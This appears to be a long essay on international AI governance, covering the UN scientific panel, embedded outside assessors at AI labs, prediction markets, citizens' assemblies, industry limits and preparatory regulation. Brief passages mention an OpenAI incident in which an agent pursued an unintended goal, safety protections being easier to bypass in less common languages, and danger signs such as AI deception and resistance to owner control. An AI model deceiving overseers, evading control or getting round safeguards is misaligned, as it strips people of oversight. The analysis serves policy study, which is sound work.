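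Governments disagreed about how independent the panel should be. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that developing countries wanted governments to give it some guidance and to have more say in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides wanted to keep technology companies from influencing it. The UN General Assembly requires panel members to disclose conflicts of interest before and after their appointment, but four of the 40 work mainly for large American technology companies. Excluding everyone with such ties would leave the panel without some of the people who know most about advanced models.

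The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes its preliminary report as a "broad consensus", meaning that no member has to endorse every point. This prevents a single member from blocking a finding, but it also gives governments less reason to treat any one sentence as settled, especially since they did not have to approve the text.

The report finds that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. It cites estimates that the United States has 75 percent of the computing power of the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15 percent. These findings support the case for a shared panel, because most governments cannot check companies' claims themselves. But the panel has to rely on what companies choose to publish.

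In its September brief on the OpenAI incident, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI identified three conditions that together could lead to a loss of control: an AI agent has a goal its developers did not intend, it is able to pursue that goal, and its environment allows it to. The panel found all three in the incident. It did not predict that people would lose control of AI on a large scale, but it also did not treat uncertainty as a reason to feel safe.

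A later brief, listed on 20 November 2026, covers what countries need to benefit from AI. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a notice from a UN innovation network, highlights the finding that users can bypass models' safety protections more easily in some less widely used languages. A government that tested a model only in English could miss this problem. Briefs reach governments quickly but go through less scientific checking than the annual reports.

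### Value judgements inside expert advice

Even a panel free of political pressure has to make choices that science cannot settle, such as how to define AI. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) criticises the preliminary report for defining AI by what systems do, without mentioning the people who design and train them. He argues that this attempt at neutrality is itself political, because policies based on the definition may overlook developers' responsibility. His worry is reasonable, although the report also attributes harm mainly to design and deployment decisions.

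Caution can distort advice too. *Science-based policymaking* (Kurtulmus 2026) describes a city deciding whether to improve its sea defences, whose citizens want experts to be moderately cautious. Climate scientists think the chance of a damaging rise in sea level is about 15 percent, but report 18 percent to be safe. Economists think the damage would be about $125 million, but report $150 million for the same reason. Multiplying the reported figures, the city gets an expected loss of $27 million. The experts' best estimates would have given $18.75 million, so two adjustments of 20 percent produce an overestimate of 44 percent.

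With *n* adjustments of this size, the result is 1.2<sup>*n*</sup> times the best estimate. An assessment of AI risk might multiply the chance that someone steals a model, the chance that the thief can use it to make a weapon, the chance that the attack succeeds and the number of people it would kill. If four groups of experts each added 20 percent to one of these figures, the total would be about twice the best estimate. If each group instead subtracted 20 percent to avoid alarming people, the total would be about 41 percent of the best estimate.

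Kurtulmus concludes that individual scientists cannot solve this problem, because they do not know how others will use their figures. The body that combines the evidence has to look for such choices and correct them. For AI, that body could ask each group for its best estimate and range, then apply caution once at the end. This would be an easy improvement to an existing panel, although someone would still have to decide how much caution the public wants.

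### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Late in 2026, two leading AI companies let outside assessors see evidence that neither published research nor a UN panel could provide. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it was giving a team from METR access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything, because some information would help criminals or competitors. It therefore argues that evaluators should see the private evidence and publish their conclusions. In November, OpenAI described agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

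| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Assessors** | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| **Access** | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| **Redaction** | Can require some redactions | Can redact confidential information |
| **Publication** | Cannot veto reports | Can request delays, but assessors publish independently |

The power to redact can greatly limit what an assessment makes public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers advance faster.

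METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they affected evidence important to its findings. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing but cannot judge whether METR interpreted it correctly. METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second team with the same access might have reached a different conclusion.

The access still led to a useful disagreement. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the assessors agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders who had seen only the public version of Anthropic's report would have had a weaker basis for that second judgment.

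EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. The companies chose their assessors and agreed to the terms voluntarily, so they may be able to offer worse terms when the news is bad. A government regulator could make the arrangement more secure by requiring access, or by appointing a second team to review redacted evidence in private. Because METR works at both companies, it can compare them, but any blind spot it has will affect both assessments.

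### Voting on goals and betting on policies

In 2000, the American economist Robin Hanson proposed futarchy, a much more radical epistemic institution, which he summed up as "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". Citizens or their representatives would vote on what they wanted and how to measure it. Traders would then bet on which policies would achieve it, and the government would adopt a policy if market prices showed that it was likely to help.

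Suppose a group of states is considering inspections of AI companies. The states agree on an index from 0 to 100 that combines safety and prosperity, and will measure it in five years. Traders can buy an asset that pays $1 for each point of the index. It trades in two markets:

- In the first market, trades count only if the states adopt inspections, and the asset costs $62.
- In the second market, trades count only if the states reject inspections, and the asset costs $57.

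If a trade does not count, everyone gets their money back. The prices imply that traders expect the index to be 5 points higher with inspections, so the states adopt them. A trader who thinks inspections would bring the index to 66 can buy at $62 and expect to make $4. Such purchases push the price up, and sales by people who expect less push it down. Anyone with good information therefore has a reason to use it, including people whom a government would never invite onto a panel.

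MetaDAO, an organisation that uses cryptocurrency tokens, has made decisions in this way since late 2023. For each proposal, traders buy and sell MetaDAO's token in two markets. Trades in the first take effect only if the proposal passes, and trades in the second only if it fails. The proposal passes if the average price over several days is sufficiently higher in the first market. In early 2024, an offer by the investment firm Pantera Capital to buy $50,000 of tokens failed under this rule.

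MetaDAO's experience shows that an organisation can run on conditional prices. It is much weaker evidence that governments could, because MetaDAO's goal was unusually easy to measure. A token has a price every day, but the effects of a treaty would take years to measure. And no one can check what the token would have been worth if Pantera's offer had passed.

### Problems with conditional prices

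Conditional prices can make a correlation look like a causal effect. Suppose the next five years are equally likely to be calm or dangerous. Without inspections, the index would be 80 if the period is calm and 40 if it is dangerous, and inspections would add 5 points in either case. But traders expect governments to adopt inspections mainly if they learn that danger is coming, so they put the probability of adoption at 80 percent if the period is dangerous and 20 percent if it is calm.

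If governments adopt inspections, there is an 80 percent chance that the times are dangerous, so the asset's price in that market would be 0.8 × 45 + 0.2 × 85 = $53. In the other market, it would be 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 80 = $72. Inspections therefore appear to reduce the index by 19 points, although they would actually raise it by 5. Hospitals can look dangerous in a similar way because sick people go there.

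The problem is smaller if the government decides only on the basis of prices and has no information that traders lack. The government could also make some decisions at random and count only the trades in those cases. The two prices in the example would then be $65 and $60, which correctly show a gain of 5. But if governments decided at random only 5 percent of the time, traders would get their money back in the other 95 percent and have little reason to study the question. Few governments would also want to decide randomly about a dangerous technology.

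Markets on distant events may also attract too few traders. At an interest rate of 4 percent, someone who ties up $62 for five years gives up about $13 in interest, more than the $4 the well-informed trader expected to gain. Organisers could pay interest on deposits or subsidise trading, but either would make the market more expensive to run.

A company that would lose a lot of money from inspections might also spend heavily to push down the price. Hanson argues that this should attract informed traders, who can profit by betting against the manipulator. He tested the idea with Ryan Oprea and David Porter in a laboratory experiment, published in 2006, in which some traders received a bonus for raising an asset's price. The other traders compensated by selling more readily, and prices were about as accurate as in markets without manipulators.

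Real markets may be less resilient, especially if few people trade. During the 2012 American presidential election, a single trader on the betting site Intrade lost about $4 million backing Mitt Romney. The economists David Rothschild and Rajiv Sethi found that this trader had placed about a third of the money bet on Romney in the two weeks before the election. Nobody knows whether the trader was trying to manipulate the market or was just wrong, but governments would need to guard against both.

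Catastrophes are an even harder problem, since winners cannot collect if civilisation collapses. Suppose rapid AI development would bring the index to 70 if all went well, but had a 20 percent chance of destroying civilisation and reducing the index to 0. The expected index is 56, but traders who care only about bets they can collect would pay up to $70. If slower development would reliably bring the index to 60, market prices would favour the worse policy. Futarchy is therefore badly suited to the most extreme risks, unless traders bet on early warning signs instead.

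### Forecasts without a market

People can also combine forecasts without using money. In a study published in 2017, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,400 volunteers to prediction markets or to prediction polls, in which people state probabilities and update them. The volunteers forecast 261 political and economic events over two seasons of a tournament funded by an American intelligence research agency. Market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the polls. But the polls were more accurate than the markets when the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and adjusted for the tendency of averages to be too cautious.

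A scientific panel would find such a poll much easier to use than a market. Members would give probabilities for events they expect to matter, and readers could later check how accurate those probabilities were.

AI models can make forecasts too. In 2024, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues compared the median forecast of twelve language models on 31 yes-or-no questions with the forecasts of 925 people in a three-month tournament. They found no statistically significant difference in accuracy. With only 31 questions, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference, but the best models of late 2026 are far more capable than those tested.

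Cheap forecasts would be especially useful to governments that cannot afford large teams of experts. But many governments might rely on a few similar models and make the same mistakes, as with the shared panel. The companies that develop those models would also have a stake in forecasts about AI regulation, so governments should at least compare models from several developers and keep a public record of their accuracy.

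### Assemblies chosen by lot

Markets and forecasting polls produce forecasts, but someone else has to choose the goals. Citizens' assemblies let ordinary people weigh both evidence and values. Members are chosen by lot (sortition, one of the mechanisms on Karnofsky's list). They hear from and question experts, then discuss the issue before voting.

Ireland's Citizens' Assembly consisted of 99 randomly selected citizens and a judge as chair. It spent five weekends on abortion, which the constitution then almost entirely banned. In April 2017, 64 percent of the members who voted supported allowing abortion without restriction as to reason. In a referendum the following year, 66 percent of voters chose to repeal the ban. The public thus supported the assembly's conclusion, but the assembly's effect on the referendum is hard to determine because there was no comparable electorate without an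 assembly.

A global assembly is possible but harder to connect to a decision. In 2021 the organisers of the Global Assembly on the climate crisis chose places at random, weighted by population. Local organisations recruited candidates there, and a second lottery selected 100 people who roughly matched the world's population in age, sex, education and other characteristics. They met online for 68 hours over eleven weeks, with interpreters, and presented a declaration at the UN climate conference in Glasgow. No government had promised to act on it, and it had little visible effect on the negotiations.

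The sample was also small. If the world's people were evenly divided on a question, even a random group of 100 could easily be ten percentage points off. People who accept an invitation may also differ from those who decline. Larger assemblies are more representative, but 1,000 people would struggle to hold a single conversation.

AI may make larger discussions easier. In a 2024 study in *Science*, Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues tested an AI mediator with more than 5,000 people in Britain. Members of small groups wrote their views on a political question. The system drafted statements that the whole group might support, predicted how each member would rank them, and revised the top-ranked one after members criticised it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards.

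People may prefer a statement because it is clear and fair, or because it leaves out something they would rather not hear. The experiment measured agreement and the quality of the statements, not whether groups made better decisions. Using a mediator for a question such as how to inspect AI companies would require testing whether it keeps inconvenient facts in the discussion.

### When governments ignore good advice

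Better information does little to help a government that rarely uses it. Suppose correct advice can prevent a loss of 100 units, advisers are right 70 percent of the time, and a government follows their advice 20 percent of the time. The advice then prevents 0.7 × 0.2 × 100 = 14 units of loss on average. Improving the advisers' accuracy to 90 percent raises this to 18. Persuading the government to follow the advice 40 percent of the time, with accuracy still at 70 percent, raises it to 28.

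France's citizens' convention on climate shows how hard persuasion can be. President Macron promised to submit its proposals "without filter" to parliament or a referendum, or to enact them directly by regulation. The convention's 150 randomly chosen members produced 149 proposals in 2020. Macron rejected three immediately, and the government weakened or dropped many others. When the members met again in 2021, they rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average.

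Governments may also influence the advice before they receive it. Kurtulmus points out that politicians and advisers both have reasons to shape evidence to make a policy the public would oppose look acceptable. For example, a minister can ask experts only about the benefits of a new AI model, then truthfully announce that they found large benefits. Publishing the questions as well as the answers would make this easier to notice. A law could also require governments to reply to each recommendation by a fixed date, though they would not have to agree with it.

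### Trying new methods in small communities

Governments are reluctant to experiment with how they make decisions, so some reformers suggest testing new methods in companies, research fields and voluntary communities first. Political opposition can easily stop official trials. In 2003 the Pentagon's research agency planned a market, which Hanson had helped to design, for betting on political events in the Middle East. Two senators accused the agency of letting people bet on terrorism, and the Pentagon cancelled the market the next day.

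Small communities can also test methods faster. Suppose one forecasting method is right 70 percent of the time and another 80 percent. Researchers would need to try each on about 290 separate questions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. A UN panel that made five forecasts a year would take almost six decades to make 290, while an online community could ask that many questions in a few months.

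Researchers have already run useful trials of prediction markets. Anna Dreber and colleagues (2015) gave psychologists money to bet on whether other teams could repeat the results of published experiments. The market correctly predicted 29 of 41 outcomes, or 71 percent, compared with 58 percent for a survey taken beforehand, though luck could explain some of that gap. In a study of internal prediction markets at Google, Ford and another company, Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz (2015) found that market forecasts had up to 25 percent less squared error than forecasts by the companies' own experts.

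Many new methods fail because their inventors expect too much unpaid work. People may like the idea of a shared encyclopedia or a system for reviewing one another's research but not volunteer their time for it. Outsiders can also build something that does not solve a problem its users have, and the failure makes those users less willing to try the next idea. Researchers who know a field well can avoid some of these failures by testing a method on their own work before turning it into an institution. Sometimes improving a familiar tool, such as a survey of experts, works better than inventing a new one.

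A method's success in a small community is limited evidence that it would work for governments. Psychologists betting a few dollars on each other's experiments have little reason to manipulate prices, while an AI company facing inspections might have billions of dollars at stake. Small groups also tend to share goals, which makes it easier for them to agree on what to measure. Their trials can show whether people will take part and whether a method is accurate on questions with quick answers, but not whether rival states would accept its results.

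Reformers could reduce this gap by running new methods alongside existing bodies. For instance, volunteers and AI models could forecast how many serious AI incidents the UN panel will report next year, while the panel's members give their own estimates. Nobody would have to act on the results, so the trial would need no treaty and little money. If one method was consistently more accurate, the panel could cite it, and governments could decide later whether to give it a formal role. There would still be too few cases to test forecasts of rare catastrophes directly.

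## Building on existing bodies while preparing for larger change

A forecasting trial beside the UN panel would require little from governments now and might lead to something larger later. Supporters of several programmes for governing advanced AI take the same approach, starting with existing institutions and treating the first steps as preparation for bigger changes. The least ambitious programme leaves all existing bodies in place and aims to make them work better as a whole.

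### Managing a regime complex

The political scientists Robert Keohane and David Victor developed this programme for climate policy in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011). They thought governments were unlikely to agree on one comprehensive treaty, because their interests differed too much and few knew what they could deliver. Climate change also consists of several problems that involve different governments and industries, such as protecting forests and replacing the gases in refrigerators.

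Governments that rely on a set of loosely linked agreements can deal with each problem separately and change one agreement without reopening the rest. In 2016 they amended the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, to phase down refrigerant gases called HFCs, which do little harm to ozone but strongly warm the climate. The treaty already covered the industry that makes HFCs, so negotiators could leave coal and oil to other meetings.

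Keohane and Victor thought that the parts of a collection of agreements should fit together, last, set clear rules and reflect good evidence. They should also be fair and accountable.

Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick applied the idea to AI in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They thought a single AI agency was unlikely and expected different bodies to take on scientific assessment, standards, security and the sharing of benefits. A reformer who agrees with them would first look for missing connections between those bodies. For instance, governments could arrange for an alert on the new US-China channel to also reach the UN panel.

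Overlap helps when several bodies do the same job. If three bodies work independently and each has a 50 percent chance of noticing a dangerous model, the chance that at least one notices it is 87.5 percent. But some jobs require several bodies to succeed in turn. If one body has to notice the model, a second has to test it and a third has to order its withdrawal, and each succeeds half the time, the chance of stopping the model is 12.5 percent.

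Many bodies publish principles for AI, but the European Commission is the only international body that can readily order a model off a market, and it can do so only within Europe. Supporters of a central agency object that better coordination among these bodies would not create a worldwide power that none of them has. Roberts and colleagues accept this weakness because they expect rivalry between states to block anything stronger.

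### Open global investment

Company law and stock markets already govern the firms that lead in AI. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes building on them. One or more companies would develop AGI and sell shares to investors around the world, including foreign governments. The companies would accept stricter internal governance, and their host government would set rules for responsible development. Investors would also need some protection against a government seizing their shares. States could add international agreements where useful and feasible.

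Bostrom calls the status quo an "imperfect and partial approximation" of this model, so the first steps could be small. For example, a company could sell its shares more widely, and its host government could promise not to seize foreign investors' shares. Bostrom developed the model so that people could compare it with proposals based on three famous projects, and he does not claim great confidence in it.

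| Model | Who would run AGI development | What founders would need first |
|---|---|---|
| **Manhattan Project** | One government | A large state programme |
| **CERN** | Member states, through a shared laboratory | A treaty and public money |
| **Intelsat** | Member states, through a jointly owned enterprise | A treaty and agreed ownership shares |
| **Open global investment** | One or more companies, under a host government's rules | Mostly existing companies and law |

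Bostrom argues that his model would include more people than the alternatives, suit the interests of those already involved and be more practical, especially if AGI arrives soon. He also expects it to be robust because, as *open global investment comparisons and critique* explains, it relies on property rights, which people have tested in practice far more than any newly designed scheme.

Shares might also give rival countries less reason to race. Suppose AGI is worth 100 units to whoever develops it first, and a country that is behind can spend 10 units for a 20 percent chance of winning. Racing is worth 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10 units, and staying out is worth nothing. Now suppose the country owns a fraction *s* of the leading company. Staying out is worth 100*s*, but racing is worth 10 + 80*s*, because the country keeps its shares and still has an 80 percent chance that the leader wins and they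 pay out. Staying out is better only if *s* is greater than one half.

If a country would lose its shares by racing, owning a little over 10 percent would be enough to keep it out of the race. But a host government that could take shares from a rival could take them from anyone, which is the risk Bostrom wants to reduce.

Critics of the model object strongly to the money it would bring to founders and early investors. Some think these people have made a catastrophe more likely and should not gain wealth or influence as a result. Supporters answer that a host government could still tax them, perhaps by adding 10 percentage points to the tax on incomes above $1 trillion. But a rate close to 100 percent would amount to confiscation, which the model rules out.

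Selling shares worldwide would not spread the gains evenly either. The richest tenth of adults own about three-quarters of the world's wealth, and the poorest half own about 2 percent. Many people could get a meaningful stake only if their governments bought one for them.

Shareholders may also care more about profit than about harm to everyone else. Liability law could partly correct this. Robin Hanson, who proposed futarchy, suggested that a developer whose AI causes harm *H* should pay (*M* + *H*) × *F*<sup>*N*</sup>. Legislators would choose *M*, a fixed amount, and *F*, a multiplier greater than 1. *N* is the number of danger signs that contributed to the accident, out of eight, including self-improvement, intentional deception and resistance to the owner's control.

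If *M* is $1 million, *F* is 2 and the harm is $4 million, the developer would pay $5 million with no danger signs, $40 million with three and $1.28 billion with all eight. Near misses would therefore be expensive enough to make companies more careful. The rule works less well for the worst accidents, because no company or insurer could pay for them.

Supporters see an advantage in keeping companies and government separate, since a risky project would need the approval of both, whereas a state-run project would need only the government's. The model is still only as safe as the host government's rules, which Bostrom largely leaves unspecified. People who think nobody should build superintelligence reject the model regardless of who owns the shares.

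### Limits agreed among AI companies

A company's shareholders have little reason to slow it down while its competitors keep going. In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders suggested that the leading AI labs should agree on limits. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a shared measure of progress. He wanted labs to commit to stopping at a first limit until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

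Eight days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but labs would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that Altman and Brockman wanted limits even on AI that shared human goals, because a system far beyond human understanding might also be beyond human control. According to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that broke it.

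Their suggested measure, perplexity, shows how well a model predicts text. The model reads one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its log-perplexity, or loss, is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A better model has a lower loss. Suppose the correct tokens in a short text had probabilities of 1, ½, ½ and ¼. The loss is (0 + 0.69 + 0.69 + 1.39)/4 = 0.69, and the perplexity is *e*<sup>0.69</sup>, or 2. This means the model's uncertainty was, on average, equivalent to a choice between two equally likely tokens.

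Unlike a limit on computing power, a limit on loss would not weaken as training methods improved, because loss measures the model itself. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), researchers can also use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage of training.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, offered to work on shared measures and published his company's own loss figures. But he objected to using loss as the basis for a limit, for three reasons:

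- Loss misses much of what makes a model capable. It measures a model after pretraining, before reinforcement learning teaches it to write code or solve scientific problems.
- Labs could easily game it. A lab might, for example, leave out useful training text until after the measurement.
- Labs that could not lower their loss any further would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which the limit does not cover.

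Labs also divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes its loss per token look lower. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the values of −ln *p* add up to 105 for each. The model that divides the passage into 150 tokens has a loss per token of 0.70, while the one that divides it into 200 has a loss per token of 0.53. Labs could fix this by measuring loss per character. They would also need a shared test text that none of them had trained on, since OpenAI used text from its own private code.

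Speed may be harder to deal with. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. If two limits on loss were 0.02 apart, a lab would have taken eleven months to get from one to the next at the old rate but would take about seven weeks at the new one, which is very little time to develop and check new safeguards.

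Some critics do not want companies to set the limits at all. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should police itself. He was responding to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress. Karpf agrees that competition makes AI more dangerous, but he notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, so a slower race could help it.

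In November Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, with principles for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them as risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the most advanced AI more generally. Legislation would answer part of Karpf's objection, because elected governments would decide what the companies had to do.

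### Radical optionality

A group of companies has no legal power over a member that breaks its promise. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI give this as one reason governments must prepare to regulate, however good the industry's own standards are. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while quickly building the ability to regulate well later.

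People who favor building on existing bodies while preparing for larger change assume that AI as transformative as the industrial revolution may arrive within ten years, and that nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it. They also assume that a technology with such important military uses will eventually need some government oversight, and that governments need years to build the institutions that provide it. Someone who accepts these assumptions has good reason to begin preparing immediately, but much less reason to write detailed rules.

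Winter and Bullock first propose that companies publish whatever they can safely disclose and report more sensitive findings to a secure government office. This need not be a heavy burden, since a rule that the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to each send the government an email every few months. A whistleblower law would protect employees who reported serious dangers even when nobody had broken a law.

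Governments would also improve their own expertise. They could, for example, pay AI specialists more and keep a reserve of company experts to call on in an emergency. Winter and Bullock also want officials to help labs protect their models from theft, since a government cannot control a model that a foreign power has already copied.

The legal powers should be easy to update. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run for its base model. Had the bill become law, legislators would have needed a new bill to change the threshold, while a regulator could have changed it much faster. Another option is a conditional rule, which takes effect only if a specified event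 occurs.

The "radical" part is the spending. Winter and Bullock argue that governments should pay almost any price for useful preparation, because even a 5 percent chance of improving the transition to transformative AI would justify the money. But because this argument covers only money, it does not help a government choose between projects that need the same few experts, and it does not account for the chance that preparation will do harm.

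Critics worry that officials with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that strict rules will become necessary, and preparation would bring them into force three years sooner, preventing 100 units of harm a year. Preparation would then prevent an expected 0.05 × 3 × 100 = 15 units of harm. Subtracting 2 units for the effort of preparing leaves a net gain of 13. But suppose strict rules would do 200 units of harm if they turned out to be unnecessary, and preparation made officials 7 percentage points more likely to impose them by mistake. The expected loss would be 0.95 × 0.07 × 200 = 13.3 units, slightly more than the net gain.

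Winter and Bullock reply that their measures mostly give governments information and staff, which are hard to abuse, and that elected politicians should supervise the agencies. They left out wider emergency powers because governments could use them to punish opponents. They also suggest allowing officials to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders.

Supporters of stronger rules think preparation is too little. In June, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that policies of this kind "are not enough", although they had felt like all that was possible. Political conditions had already begun to change. In April, Winter and Bullock had written that a treaty banning the most advanced AI had no realistic chance in the near future. Such a treaty is still a distant prospect, but by the end of November the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were both calling for limits on their own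 industry.

Winter and Bullock's programme is also mainly for governments with AI companies to regulate. Winter and Bullock want allies to share test results, as Britain and the United States do, but most countries would still depend on what those allies chose to tell them. Winter and Bullock also do not specify how much evidence should be required to move from preparation to regulation.

### Blueprints kept ready for a crisis

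Some reformers expect a crisis to determine when larger change happens. In *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007), the political scientists Giovanni Capoccia and Daniel Kelemen argue that people's choices matter much more than usual at a critical juncture. At other times, existing rules and the people who benefit from them leave little room for choice. Capoccia and Kelemen judge the importance of a juncture partly by how long its effects last compared with the juncture itself. If six months of negotiation created an institution that lasted fifty years, the ratio would be 100 to 1.

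A juncture does not guarantee change, because governments may seriously consider a new arrangement and then return to the old one. The breach at OpenAI in July 2026 led to a UN inquiry and a Security Council meeting, but neither gave any international body new powers.

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the American political scientist John Kingdon argued that major change becomes likely when people recognise a problem, have a workable proposal and face favourable politics at the same time. A crisis can expose a problem and change the politics within days, but a proposal takes much longer to prepare, so some opportunities pass before one is ready. The economist Milton Friedman similarly wrote that what people do in a crisis depends on "the ideas that are lying around".

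Besides describing the finished institution, a usable blueprint needs a draft legal text and a list of founding members, with a reason for each to join. Officials would also need to know who would pay and which staff could start work in the first week, probably on loan from existing bodies. Any inspection methods should already have passed a trial, since nobody will have time to invent them. The blueprint should also include a review date, because people who write rules in a panic are likely to make mistakes.

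Scher and colleagues' superintelligence treaty and Forethought's Intelsat for AGI both have draft texts, but no government has committed to either yet, and much of the technology for checking compliance still needs testing. Radical optionality could supply some of what is missing, such as trained officials and secure ways to share information.

A blueprint also has to suit the crisis that happens. If a crisis that could lead to a new institution has a 10 percent chance of occurring each year, the chance of at least one in ten years is 65 percent. Suppose a blueprint that fits the crisis raises the chance of creating a good institution by 25 percentage points. A blueprint that fits only one crisis in five would then raise the chance over the ten years by 0.65 × 0.2 × 25, or about 3 percentage points. If reformers wrote it in separate parts that they could use in four crises out of five, the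 increase would be 13 points. Rules for reporting accidents, for example, would be useful after a cyberattack, a theft or an engineered pandemic, while a ban on large training runs would be useful after far fewer events.

However, frightened people may adopt bad plans as readily as good ones. A government might use a disaster to take control of AI companies for its own purposes, and its plan might be ready first. Publishing designs early would give critics a chance to find such dangers, but it could also help opponents organise against a good plan.

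### Viatopia

In *Viatopia* (2026), published by Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill proposes aiming for "viatopia", an intermediate state of society that is on course for a nearly ideal future, whatever that future turns out to be. He does not think humanity can get through the arrival of superintelligence by solving one urgent problem at a time. Society can work towards viatopia without first deciding what the ideal future is, just as a teenager who has not chosen a career can still benefit from a good education.

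MacAskill rejects utopianism, which he defines as working out an ideal final society and then aiming for it. People in every generation have been confident about what a perfect society would look like, and their descendants have found many of those visions appalling. He sees no reason to think people today would do better.

He has more sympathy for what the writer Kevin Kelly calls protopianism, the piecemeal improvement that Popper recommended. But superintelligence may bring many huge problems at once, so people will need some way to decide which matter most. For example, they may have to choose between speeding up AI to cure diseases sooner and slowing it down to gain time for better security and cooperation. Someone who looks only at the most urgent problem may choose a quick benefit and lose something much more valuable later.

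To describe viatopia, MacAskill adapts Rawls's idea of primary goods, which are things that rational people want whatever else they want. For a society, these might include material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. He adds conditions that would help people choose well, such as keeping many futures possible and organising public debate so that better arguments win over time. The "long reflection" that he previously proposed with the philosopher Toby Ord is one possible form of viatopia. It would be a safe and stable period in which people work out what the best society would be.

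A simple example shows when an intermediate goal is better than a final one. Suppose the right final society is worth 100 units and a wrong one is worth 10. A reformer who aims directly at one ideal, and has probability *q* of being right, can expect 10 + 90*q* units. A reformer who aims first for viatopia, an intermediate society from which people have probability *r* of finding and reaching the right one, can expect 10 + 90*r*. Viatopia is the better goal whenever *r* is greater than *q*. Few people can justify a high value of *q*, so this is a strong argument against utopian plans. But *r* may be low too, since a small group could take control of the intermediate society or its people could stop looking for something better.

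MacAskill's conditions can also conflict. He wants many futures to remain possible, but he wants viatopian institutions to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. Faster technological progress may bring abundance but also raise the risk of catastrophe. He presents his list as provisional and leaves concrete institutions to later essays, so a government that liked the idea would not yet know what to do first.

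People with very different politics could therefore claim viatopia as their own. Supporters of free markets might argue that competition, with taxes on harm to others, already lets a good future emerge without anyone defining it. Others would put a global assembly in charge. Charbel Raphael argues in a reply to MacAskill that no single framework is enough. He would combine local experiments, a budget for solving urgent problems and viatopia as a shared goal. He expects the shared goal to be the hardest part because common values usually develop through history.

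MacAskill's wider research concerns how to make the long-term future much better as well as how to avoid disaster. According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, he thinks the strongest argument against this research is that people may not be able to make the future much better. The same doubt applies to viatopia, because improving humanity's ability to choose its future does not give an inspector a clear task the way preventing a particular kind of accident does.

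### Combining the approaches or postponing the choice

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord recommended exploring new international institutions, "both incremental and revolutionary", to reduce the risk of human extinction. He also wanted governments to raise the Biological Weapons Convention's budget from $1.4 million to $80 million and give it the power to investigate suspected breaches. That would be a very large change to an existing treaty, and a reformer could arrive at it by starting from either existing institutions or an ideal design.

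Exploring both kinds of institution is sensible while the work is mostly research. The choice becomes harder when one programme interferes with another. For example, if people around the world owned shares in AI companies, and governments had promised not to seize them, states could not easily give an international project a monopoly on AGI later, because they would have to buy out the shareholders. At a price of $10 trillion, the buyout would cost roughly 8 percent of a year's world output.

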